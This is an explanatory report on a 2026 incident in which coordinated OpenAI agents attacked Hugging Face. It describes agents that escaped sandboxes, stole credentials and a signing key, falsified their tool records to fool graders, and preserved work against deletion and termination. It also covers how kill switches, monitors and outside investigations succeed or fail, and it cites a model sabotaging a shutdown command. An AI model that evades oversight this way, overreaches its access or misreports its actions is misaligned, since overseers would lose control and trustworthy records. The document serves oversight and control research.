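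These statements are better evidence than the after-the-fact self-reports in the two-player game, because the agents wrote them while deciding what to do. But they may not reveal the underlying cause. OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to training, which had taught its models to work together through an official tool. When the tool was unavailable, some learned to improvise other channels, and training rewarded them when this worked. Training also rewarded some agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them. An agent that wrote "peers doing it" may therefore have been following a habit from training as much as responding to the group.

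### One company and mostly one model

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. The behaviour was therefore not confined to the research model, but because the group was mixed, it is hard to say how one running only on public models would have acted.

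To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In preliminary tests after the incident, adding the instructions and software from its public coding product reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier level. OpenAI ran these tests itself. They measured single models' behaviour in ExploitGym, so they do not show what would happen once hundreds of agents had found each other.

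Agents were also more likely to join the board when their tasks were difficult and when OpenAI let them work for longer. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test joined. The figure of more than 90% applies only to agents that were already on the board, so it does not mean that nine out of ten agents will join an attack.

The agents may also have found it unusually easy to cooperate. They often understood notes that seemed too short to make sense, and METR suggests this was because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. Agents with different owners, models and aims might misunderstand or distrust each other more. However, METR notes reports of similar improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

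## Stopping a group of agents: tests and operating records

OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym agents on 19 July 2026 and was still finding copies of the models involved on 29 July. The shutdown took ten days even though OpenAI owned the agents, the machines and the records. Besides ending the agents' runs, OpenAI had to deal with the accounts, keys and files they had left behind, which others could use. It has since built a faster switch, which it says can cut off a model within 35 seconds. The records from 2026 show that an operator can stop agents it has identified on its own machines, but they include no test of stopping a group with several owners.

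### What a kill switch acts on

Every kill switch takes away something specific that agents need. In the refund example, the manager could end the refund agent's process, cancel its password for the payment service, disconnect it from the network or freeze the message board. Any of these would stop the refund, but they leave different things in place. The agent keeps running and posting notes if the manager only cancels its password. Ending the process leaves the password valid, so another agent with a copy could still pay the refund.

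| Layer | Who can act on it | What stops | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running processes | Whoever runs the machine | The agent's work on that machine | Its notes, its credentials and programs it started elsewhere |
| Model output | Whoever runs the model | The agent's next decision | Programs that no longer need the model |
| Credentials | The service that accepts them | Access to that service | The agent itself and its other credentials |
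| Network access | Whoever runs the network | Contact with outside systems | Work inside the network and copies already sent out |
| Shared records | Whoever runs the store | Coordination through that store | The agents, their own copies and other channels |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Whoever holds the files | New agents running on those files | Every other copy, including downloaded ones |
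| Hosting | The company that rents out the machines | Everything on those machines | Backups elsewhere |
| Money | Whoever controls the account or wallet | Further purchases of computing power | Whatever the agent has already paid for |

Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July by disabling the credentials the agents were using, a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. It also asked the cloud company Modal to shut down a machine they were using. Hugging Face could protect its own systems but had no means of stopping the agents, and METR found that some noticed the lockout and carried on running. One considered replacing an expired token, another took the error for a temporary fault and decided to wait, and a third posted on the board that a credential no longer worked.

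The same limit applies to someone who runs only the shared record. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes agents that used an outsider's wiki to exchange information in June. When the administrator began deleting their pages, one agent noticed and made a backup intended to survive the deletions. The administrator could keep deleting pages but could not stop the agents from writing more, which only OpenAI could do.

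Programs can also outlast the agents that start them. OpenAI reports that agents installed a script on Hugging Face's machines to check for new commands every five seconds. Stopping the agent that installed the script would not have removed it. METR describes agents setting up automatic messages that reached the board after the agents had stopped.

Published work is even harder to take back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that got around its sandbox and posted a new technique to a public contest in training small language models. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was running. The technique was harmless, but a stolen password could have spread the same way, and OpenAI had no way to shut down the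 other company's agent.

### OpenAI's shutdown in July 2026

OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest public record of an operator stopping a group of agents:

| Date | What OpenAI did | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs | Processes |
| 20 July, first hours | Ended six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that they used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that they had made | Processes, shared records, credentials |
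| 20 July, later | Blocked new ExploitGym runs and cut the research sandboxes' outbound network access | Processes, network |
| By 23 July | Recorded all workloads of the research model's family as shut down, and locked down the weights | Processes, weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it | Model output |
| 29 July | Shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family | Model output |

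The alert that led to the shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents took control of an underlying machine, created a new administrator account and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool. But the delay gave the agents more accounts and keys that responders would later have to find and cancel, including some for systems the responders relied on.

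Some of the agents' access on 19 July came from agents that had run earlier. On 13 July, agents had stolen the key that the software store used to sign administrator credentials, and left the key and the code for using it in a part of the store that anyone inside could read. Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found these and made themselves a new administrator credential, without needing a hidden program or an earlier agent to still be running.

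Removing 22 accounts was not enough, because any agent that found the stolen key while it was valid could make another administrator credential. OpenAI therefore also had to replace what the agents had touched. It wiped the machines it knew they had compromised and started rebuilding the surrounding cluster, its database and its storage. It later removed the software store from the research sandboxes.

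The dates also show how hard it is to know that a shutdown is complete. If every workload of the model family had stopped by 23 July, no training or use of the research model should have remained to stop on 25 July. OpenAI's report does not explain this discrepancy. The checkpoint found on 29 July had little traffic, which may be why nobody had noticed it. The 23 July statement was therefore wrong about at least one model, and only OpenAI was in a position to discover that.

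OpenAI could secure the model's weights because it had never released the model. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protected them. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run agents on their own machines, and the company cannot recall the copies.

### Why stopping 99% may not be enough

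Suppose an operator tries to stop all 1,200 agents that used the board, and each stop works 99% of the time. On average, 12 agents keep running. If the stops succeed or fail independently of each other, the chance of stopping every agent is 0.99^1200, or about six in a million. To have an even chance of stopping them all, the operator would need a failure rate of about one in 1,730 attempts. A 99% chance would require a rate of about one in 119,000.

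If an operator stops 99% of the agents and starts no more, the 12 that remain can recruit only each other. One agent was enough to start the main board in July. Its note had drawn 53 agents within three hours, and METR counted 76 after six. But that agent could recruit from the tens of thousands that OpenAI had already started. Many of those were stuck on impossible tasks, and all were connected to the same store, so others could read the note almost at once.

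An operator therefore has to prevent new runs as well as end the current ones. Early in July, OpenAI erased the first board but restarted the tests, and the new agents had another board within a day. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from starting, and its report mentions no further board.

Real failures are also unlikely to be independent, because agents tend to survive a stop for a shared reason, such as running on a machine missing from the operator's list. The survivors may then be a whole team that can still communicate, rather than 12 agents scattered at random. The checkpoint of 29 July was a failure of this kind, since every agent running on it would have escaped the earlier stop.

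### Whether stopping the leaders would be enough

Stopping a few coordinators would be much easier than stopping 1,200 agents. Activity on the board fell sharply after the main coordinators of the intrusion stopped on 12 July, but many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, which could also explain the fall.

METR gives another possible reason. The intrusion had produced nothing useful for fooling the grader, so agents may have been losing interest in it anyway. The leading coordinator on the board had hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test, and seems to have moved on when agents found no connection.

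The mass stop provides evidence about the process layer. METR found that it ended a large part of two batches of agents that had started at different times, so it is unlikely that they had all used up their budgets at once. The agents had not discussed an approaching end and probably had no chance to submit their work. If an outside process ended their runs, as METR suspects, it did so without their cooperation while they were in the middle of an attack.

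Researchers could test whether a group depends on its coordinators by starting several identical groups in a sealed environment. They would stop the coordinators in some groups and the same number of randomly chosen agents in others, then compare how much the remaining agents achieved. OpenAI and METR describe no such experiment. Without such a test, an operator who stops only the coordinators is assuming that no other agent will take over.

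### Control Room

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models in its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system tracks every research job that uses a model, including training, testing and data processing, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

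1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or orders a stop.
2. The monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. When the job next asks for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions and may rely on a stored one. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay. The system also fails closed. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again, so an agent could not keep itself running by disabling the switch. This protection covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it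 to other research.

Control Room acts on model output, so it would stop an agent from making further decisions, but a script like the one on Hugging Face's machines could keep running without the model. The refusal also takes place in OpenAI's own software, so it would have no effect on another company's agents or on a copy of the weights running elsewhere. OpenAI's public products have separate arrangements.

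The 35 seconds is OpenAI's own figure, and it applies to a job that someone has already decided to stop. To stop a group, responders first have to work out which jobs belong to it. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of the tens of thousands in the test, and some had joined under names they had made up. Responders can avoid this problem by stopping everything of the same kind, but this also interrupts many agents that have done nothing wrong. OpenAI's August report describes plans for a tool that would halt tests by type of job, agent or task.

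### Where the time goes

In recent incidents, most of the delay came before anyone gave the order to stop, or because an automatic stop failed. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run at OpenAI found a gap in its sandbox's network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it continued until staff ended it by hand.

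| Case | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes | From the alert until responders began stopping runs |
| UK AI Security Institute, 28 July | About 1 hour | From detection until containment |
| OpenAI, 20 September | About 2.5 hours | From the alert until staff ended the run |
| Control Room, from November | Up to 35 seconds | From the decision until the model's output stops |

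These figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the organisations. In the July case at the UK institute, which tests AI models for the British government, an OpenAI model used real outside accounts during a hacking exercise. OpenAI reports that the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and that staff stopped the related tests and isolated the machines.

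In August OpenAI had set out a rule for the most serious alerts. On-call staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The September run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. Detection worked, since someone saw the alert within minutes, but it is unclear whether the rule applied to this alert or what staff did in the meantime.

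Thirty-five seconds is short compared with the almost 13 hours that agents took in the July attack to get from a single Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several clusters. If Control Room had existed in July but responders had still needed five and a half hours to decide, it would have saved very little time. A faster switch helps most when a monitor can trigger it without waiting for a person. OpenAI has been working on a link between the monitor and the switch that would end a test if the staff on call did not respond.

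After its long-running model got around several restrictions, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access to the model.

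The replay tested the model on its own. When the monitor pauses a session, the user examines it and can let the model continue. This works if the user can tell what went wrong. In a group of agents, each session could look acceptable even though the sessions together cause harm, as in the refund case. The monitor would need to read the sessions together, and someone would need the authority to pause all of them.

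### Whether agents accept being stopped

Most tests of whether models resist being switched off have involved one model at a time. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown command in a controlled test. BetaNews' *OpenAI ChatGPT o3 caught sabotaging shutdown in terrifying AI test* suggests that training had probably rewarded the model more for solving problems than for obeying such commands. This explanation, which does not assume that the model wants to survive, resembles OpenAI's account of July 2026, in which training had rewarded models for finding ways around obstacles.

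Such a test is most relevant to a switch that the agent has to obey. An operator who ends a process from outside, or refuses a request for model output, does not need the agent's cooperation. Resistance then matters only if the agent can gain access to the switch, which is why the theft of the monitoring tool's credentials on 19 July was serious.

A group's work can continue even if none of its members tries to avoid being stopped, a problem that single-model tests miss. In July, METR saw agents crash or end their own runs in risky experiments that gave the rest of the board useful information. The agent that founded the board passed its research to a successor with a larger budget. On the German wiki, agents posted about preserving information in case individual agents were terminated. All of these agents might have passed a test that measured only whether they would let someone switch them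 off.

A better test for a group would be to stop some or all of its members, start new ones, and measure how much of the earlier work the new agents recover. The stolen signing key is an accidental example, because the agents of 19 July would still have found the key even if every agent that helped steal it had stopped on command.

### One switch or several

A single strong off switch is useful because responders know where to go and one team is answerable for making it work. In July, OpenAI's staff had to deal separately with runs, repositories, accounts, network links and weights, and they missed a checkpoint. A central list of every job would have made that less likely. The system can also block any job it does not recognise, including one that staff forgot to list.

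The argument against relying on a single switch is that one error can defeat it. Failing closed protects against a broken switch, but not against a working switch with the wrong list or a monitor that never sends the order. In September the automatic stop did not happen, and the agent stopped only because staff could also end the run by hand. After the July incident, OpenAI concluded that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and advised using several independent controls. It reasoned that agents may attack the controls themselves, and that a group of agents would have to get past several controls at once.

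As with monitors, a second switch helps only if it fails in different cases from the first. If each switch independently misses 1% of 1,200 agents, adding the second reduces the expected number of agents still running from 12 to 0.12. Cancelling credentials at an outside service is a better second switch to use with Control Room than another program that reads Control Room's list.

Extra switches also cause more mistaken stops, just as extra monitors raise more false alarms. Requiring two parties to agree before the work stops would prevent most of these errors but slow the response to a real emergency. A mistaken stop to a training run wastes some computing time, so it makes sense to let any one party stop it. If agents run a hospital's supply orders, a sudden stop could do harm, and the operator would need a safe way to hand the work to people.

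The argument for a single shutdown switch assumes that someone could control it. Experts whom Stan cites doubt this even for one large model, because it may run in data centres around the world that its developer does not fully control. A government could order a shutdown, as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would allow in the United States, but the order would have to reach every operator. Unidentified operators may be running downloaded weights, and some agents on blockchains pay for their own hosting.

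Stopping a group of agents with several owners already depends on several parties. Each owner can halt its own agents, and the services the agents use can cancel their access, as Hugging Face did. The owners would need to agree on who can call for a stop, and then act at nearly the same time. If one owner stops its agents today and restarts them tomorrow while another owner's agents keep running, the restarted agents may still find all the old notes.

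## Independent checks of claims of control

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside investigators read a large part of the record of the July intrusion. They established in detail what the agents did during one week, but did not test whether OpenAI's safeguards work. When members of Congress asked for the logs, OpenAI did not release them.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

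The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. The message board had 1.2 million entries, which formed just over 70,000 messages and files because agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the internal research model behind most of the attack or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on OpenAI to find and prepare the data.

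OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, starting with about 80 transcripts that its staff had selected. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 others, but the full copy of the board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI replied that this would take much longer to assemble, and chose to continue with what they had. It provided nearly all the relevant transcripts only on the third visit, in mid-August.

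### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If the transcripts were complete, the search would find an agent for every message.

The test showed that the early data was far from complete. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to their writers. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with roughly 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

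For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple search to find every agent that had used the board. The investigators again sampled 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six to a likely author, but could not trace the remaining one. METR concludes that the agents in this larger set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. It estimates that the transcripts capture a bit over 90%, because many had lost sections or ended early. With a sample of only 100, tracing 99 messages is consistent with a true share from about 94.5% to almost 100%.

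The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified some of their records. A report published after the second visit would have lacked one of the main conclusions.

Because the sample came from the board, the test could not reveal messages agents sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages in the software store. METR considers this plausible but did not check it carefully. Agents also exchanged files through an outside service and Hugging Face datasets, though METR's searches suggest that these channels carried little of the traffic.

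The test would also miss any message that an agent had deleted before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Agents had gained control of the machines running the store by 19 July, and METR had no transcripts from that day. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and thinks it unlikely that they changed the board much. A stronger test would start from a record that OpenAI did not hold. For example, Hugging Face could pick 100 of the requests its servers received during the attack, and the investigators could look for them in the transcripts.

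### Records that agents can falsify

In about 7% of the transcripts, the recorded tool use did not match what had happened. METR counted 96 clear cases, but the true number is probably higher because the search missed some, including one by the agent that founded the board. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or around 50% by looser criteria.

OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. METR, however, found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. These statements could both be true if the graders and monitors use different logs, or if OpenAI means only that nobody altered the logs after they were written. But an unaltered record of a false result still misleads a monitor that reads it. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did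 not check its claims.

If an agent writes a false entry in a tamper-evident log, the log will preserve it. An investigator therefore needs a second record from a system that the agent does not control, such as the bank's record of a payment or a website's own logs of an attack on it.

The agents' written reasoning seems to have been more reliable than their tool records. METR searched for agents that had manipulated their reasoning to fool the grader and found none. Many agents described their deception openly, apparently without expecting the grader to read their reasoning. Investigators may not be able to rely on written reasoning in future. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, released six days earlier, was "less monitorable". The office adds that safety researchers, including some OpenAI had relied on for the July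 investigation, had warned that technical changes in the model could make such investigations harder.

### Relying on AI analysts

The three investigators could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even at an average of one million tokens each, the transcripts would contain about a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages.

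These analysts were unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators tried to check the work by hand, but often found the transcripts and the analysis hard to understand. They ran 12 searches across all the transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving people or helping other agents, but did not have time to read much of the analysis from several of these searches.

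The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the action.

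Some of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not notice any lies from the analysts, but was not confident that it would have. Reading about agents that worked together against their overseers could also have made the analysts more inclined to do the same.

This affects some findings more than others. The message count and the tracing test depend on data that a person can check item by item. Claims about why agents acted, or how often they thought about deceiving people, depend much more on the analysts' judgement. METR's finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people is therefore weaker than its finding that about 1,200 agents used the board. Analysts built on another company's model might have made different mistakes, which would have helped expose some of these errors.

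### What the investigators could not examine

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, covering 26 June to 13 July. Everything else was outside the scope, including:

- how effective OpenAI's safeguards were
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident, and whether its planned repairs would work
- the message boards that agents had used during training since May
- the break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
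- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour

The investigation therefore supports OpenAI's account of the attack much better than its claim to have the problem under control. Blumenthal's letter cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week. METR gives a slightly different account, in which the agreed period was 18 days but virtually all the transcripts came from the last seven. METR also describes OpenAI as very forthcoming with additional data.

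Outsiders found some of the missing evidence without OpenAI's help. Blumenthal's letter describes researchers who discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers needed no permission because the site was public and, as with Moltbook's exposed database, the operator did not control access to the record. This kind of check only works when agents leave traces in public.

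### Who could edit the findings

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private version had more than 100. It also removed details of how the research model was trained and part of METR's method for estimating how much of the record was missing, so outsiders cannot fully repeat that estimate.

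METR's statement that OpenAI had removed nothing else important gave some protection against hidden findings. If OpenAI had insisted on hiding a major finding, METR could have changed the statement, and readers would then have known that something important was missing, though not what it was.

OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR acknowledges that some of its editing decisions were influenced by the concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions. Readers cannot tell from a statement about deleted text how much this concern softened the wording, and the problem will persist as long as companies choose whether to invite investigators.

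### Whether OpenAI's safeguards would have caught the attack

OpenAI argues in its report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident. It supports this claim with three kinds of evidence, all from its own tests.

OpenAI had turned off its cyber filters for the test. It found that they would have flagged high-risk output from ExploitGym as unsafe. But agents in ExploitGym are supposed to write attacks, so the filters would presumably also have flagged many agents that were following their instructions. These flags would not have distinguished the intrusion from the test. The filters might still have blocked the attack. METR thinks they would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this.

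The second is OpenAI's test of single models running with the instructions and software from its coding product. The third concerns "auto-review", in which a second model examines risky tool requests before they run and can block them or ask the user. OpenAI reports that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. It calls these experiments preliminary and does not give the number of runs or say how often auto-review flagged harmless actions.

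Replaying old transcripts also cannot show how the agents would have reacted to being blocked. In July, hundreds of agents shared what they learned about the controls around them. If auto-review had stopped one agent, others might have found a request that auto-review allowed. The agents could falsify tool records, so auto-review might not always have seen what an agent was doing.

OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings, but it does not say which findings. Its report describes no outside test of the claim about its safeguards. Outsiders could test that claim by choosing transcripts from the attack, from ordinary coding sessions and from legitimate security work. OpenAI would run its July safeguards on them, and the outsiders would count the missed attacks and false alarms. They would then need to repeat the test with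 live groups of agents that could adapt. Even a good result would not show whether staff would act on an alarm, since in June they investigated one and let the agents continue.

### Congress asks for the logs

In a letter released by Representative Casar's office (2026), 29 members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI on 10 August to publish the incident logs and answer 23 questions within two weeks. OpenAI replied on 31 August. Two days later, Casar (2026) wrote back that the answer was insufficient and that OpenAI had "failed to release the logs". According to Casar, OpenAI had instead referred to its conference presentation and blog post, the METR investigation, and technical reports by Hugging Face and JFrog, which makes the software store.

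Casar listed nine subjects on which questions remained unanswered. They included:

- how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission
- whether earlier tests had disconnected monitoring systems, as news reports claimed
- how often models used inside the company had exceeded their limits in the past year
- what had happened to the credentials and data that the agents took
- whether OpenAI had identified every unauthorised action, and how it knew

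METR could not answer most of these questions in its report, because they concern events outside the agreed dates or OpenAI's own response. Casar objected that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for public release. Releasing the logs would also let other researchers check the work of METR's AI analysts. But Casar's summary of the evidence is not always accurate. In the letter, Casar describes agents altering records to avoid detection but does not mention METR's finding that they were mainly trying to fool an automatic grader.

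Publishing the logs in full would expose stolen credentials and working methods of attack, and could reveal model details that OpenAI treats as trade secrets. Congressional staff could still read the logs in confidence. OpenAI could also publish a hash of the complete set, so that anyone who later obtained the logs could check whether they had been changed after the hash was published.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, withheld its records. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Casar's office criticised Anthropic for not releasing logs of its own security incidents and said the company had not disclosed how many times its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year.

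Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked whether OpenAI had refused METR any information. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). At the end of October, 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep one of its models paused until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

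### Evaluators inside the companies

An investigation after an incident can examine only the records that survive, so some companies have begun to give evaluators access before anything goes wrong. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR assessed the risk that agents used inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions.

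Evaluators can also test a control directly. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. This is better evidence than a review of documents, because the tester looked for failures Anthropic did not already know about. The test covered only part of these systems, and finding weaknesses does not show how often real agents would exploit them.

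In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, though bank examiners have legal powers and do not depend on the bank's invitation. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models.

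The companies' influence over publication varies considerably:

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What the company can do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, a version with fewer restrictions, and its raw reasoning | Review the text and refuse approval |
| METR's investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | The board and about 1,300 transcripts | Remove any non-public information |
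| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Much of what an employee can see | Require narrow redactions, but not veto a report |
| Four organisations at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Material within a scope agreed with each one | Remove confidential information and request a delay |

The terms for the June test come from METR (2026), which disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. The later arrangements give evaluators more independence, but Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors still work within a scope the company has agreed to. If that scope excludes incident response, they could spend months at OpenAI without examining why staff let a dangerous test continue.

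Companies may fail to publish even the assessments they have promised. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, filed a complaint accusing OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control. This is one group's complaint about one company, so it does not show how common such omissions are.

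Published assessments can also leave out important evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR drew on five passages of an Anthropic risk report that the public could not read, and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where this material had influenced its conclusions, so that readers could tell which ones they had to take on trust.

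### Which tests would confirm control

All these arrangements depend on one company holding the records. METR could reconstruct the July attack because OpenAI owned every agent and the board they used. If the agents had belonged to 20 companies, METR would have needed 20 agreements, and a single refusal could have left a gap in the reconstruction. The evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI face the same limit when those companies' agents interact with outside agents.

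A test of control should therefore use evidence from outside the operator wherever possible. The following table applies this to five common claims:

| Claim | A test that would confirm it | What outsiders have published |
|---|---|---|
| "The agents are isolated" | Outsiders give agents a strong reason to escape, then check other machines and outside services for contact | METR's findings disproved the claim for OpenAI's July tests, but METR did not test the rebuilt system |
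| "Everything is logged" | Outsiders pick actions at random from another party's records and look for them in the operator's log | A partial test: METR traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent, but took them from OpenAI's own data |
| "People supervise the agents" | Outsiders stage harmless violations without warning, and time how long staff take to notice and act | A partial test: METR found weaknesses in some of Anthropic's monitoring |
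| "We can stop the agents" | Outsiders order a stop without warning, then ask the services the agents use about later activity | METR did not test this at OpenAI, whose figure of 35 seconds is its own |
| "Nobody controls the agents" | Everyone who holds keys, machines, accounts or funds withdraws them in turn, while outsiders watch whether the agents continue | No such trial, but published accounts of Spore.fun identify its developer and the company hosting its agents |

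## Laws and court cases: who must answer

OpenAI could decide which records outside investigators saw and could decline to give its logs to members of Congress. But courts and regulators can compel companies to disclose evidence and make them pay for harm. In December 2026, a person harmed by several companies' agents would still depend mostly on laws written long before such agents existed. The European Union has written logging and oversight duties specifically for AI but postponed them until at least December 2027.

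### One loss and three owners

Suppose a tenant goes away for a winter weekend, and three agents share a message board about the building. The energy supplier's agent posts that the flat has used no hot water for two days and appears to be empty. The maintenance firm's agent posts that the boiler can safely stay off for 12 hours. The landlord's agent reads both notes and turns off the heating to save money. None of the agents has checked the weather forecast, and that night a pipe freezes and bursts, ruining €8,000 worth of the tenant's belongings.

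The landlord and the maintenance firm built their agents on one company's model, and the energy supplier built its agent on another's. The tenant therefore has five companies to consider suing: the landlord, the maintenance firm, the energy supplier and the two model developers.

To win a negligence claim, the tenant must prove that a company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the damage. The claim against the landlord is the strongest, because letting software turn off the heating in winter without a temperature limit is an obvious lapse. The energy supplier and the maintenance firm can reply that their notes were reasonable. The tenant would then have to show that a careful firm would have acted differently, for example by saying in its note that the boiler must stay on in freezing weather.

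Courts usually ask whether the damage would have happened without the defendant's conduct. To win against the energy supplier, the tenant would have to show that the landlord's agent read the supplier's note and would otherwise have left the heating on. Only the landlord's records are likely to show this. If the landlord did not record what its agent read, the tenant could still win against the landlord but would probably lose against the other two.

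If all three agents could control the boiler and it did not record which one sent each command, the tenant's claim might fail against everyone. Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules in such cases. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, who could not tell which of them had hit him. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. But to rely on this rule, the tenant would first have to prove that all three owners had been careless.

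Agency law makes an employer answer for what its employees do at work. Software cannot be an employee, but a court can treat its actions as those of its owner. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned one company's chatbot on its own website.

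Similar reasoning would connect the landlord to its own agent, but not to the energy supplier's agent, which the landlord never appointed. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan argues that the chain of authority breaks when agents delegate to other companies' agents without anyone choosing the combination. A deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan objects that the law does not specify which of several companies loses this defence. Its wording seems to cover all of them, so the more serious gap is that each company can still blame another company's agent, and the tenant would need records to refute that.

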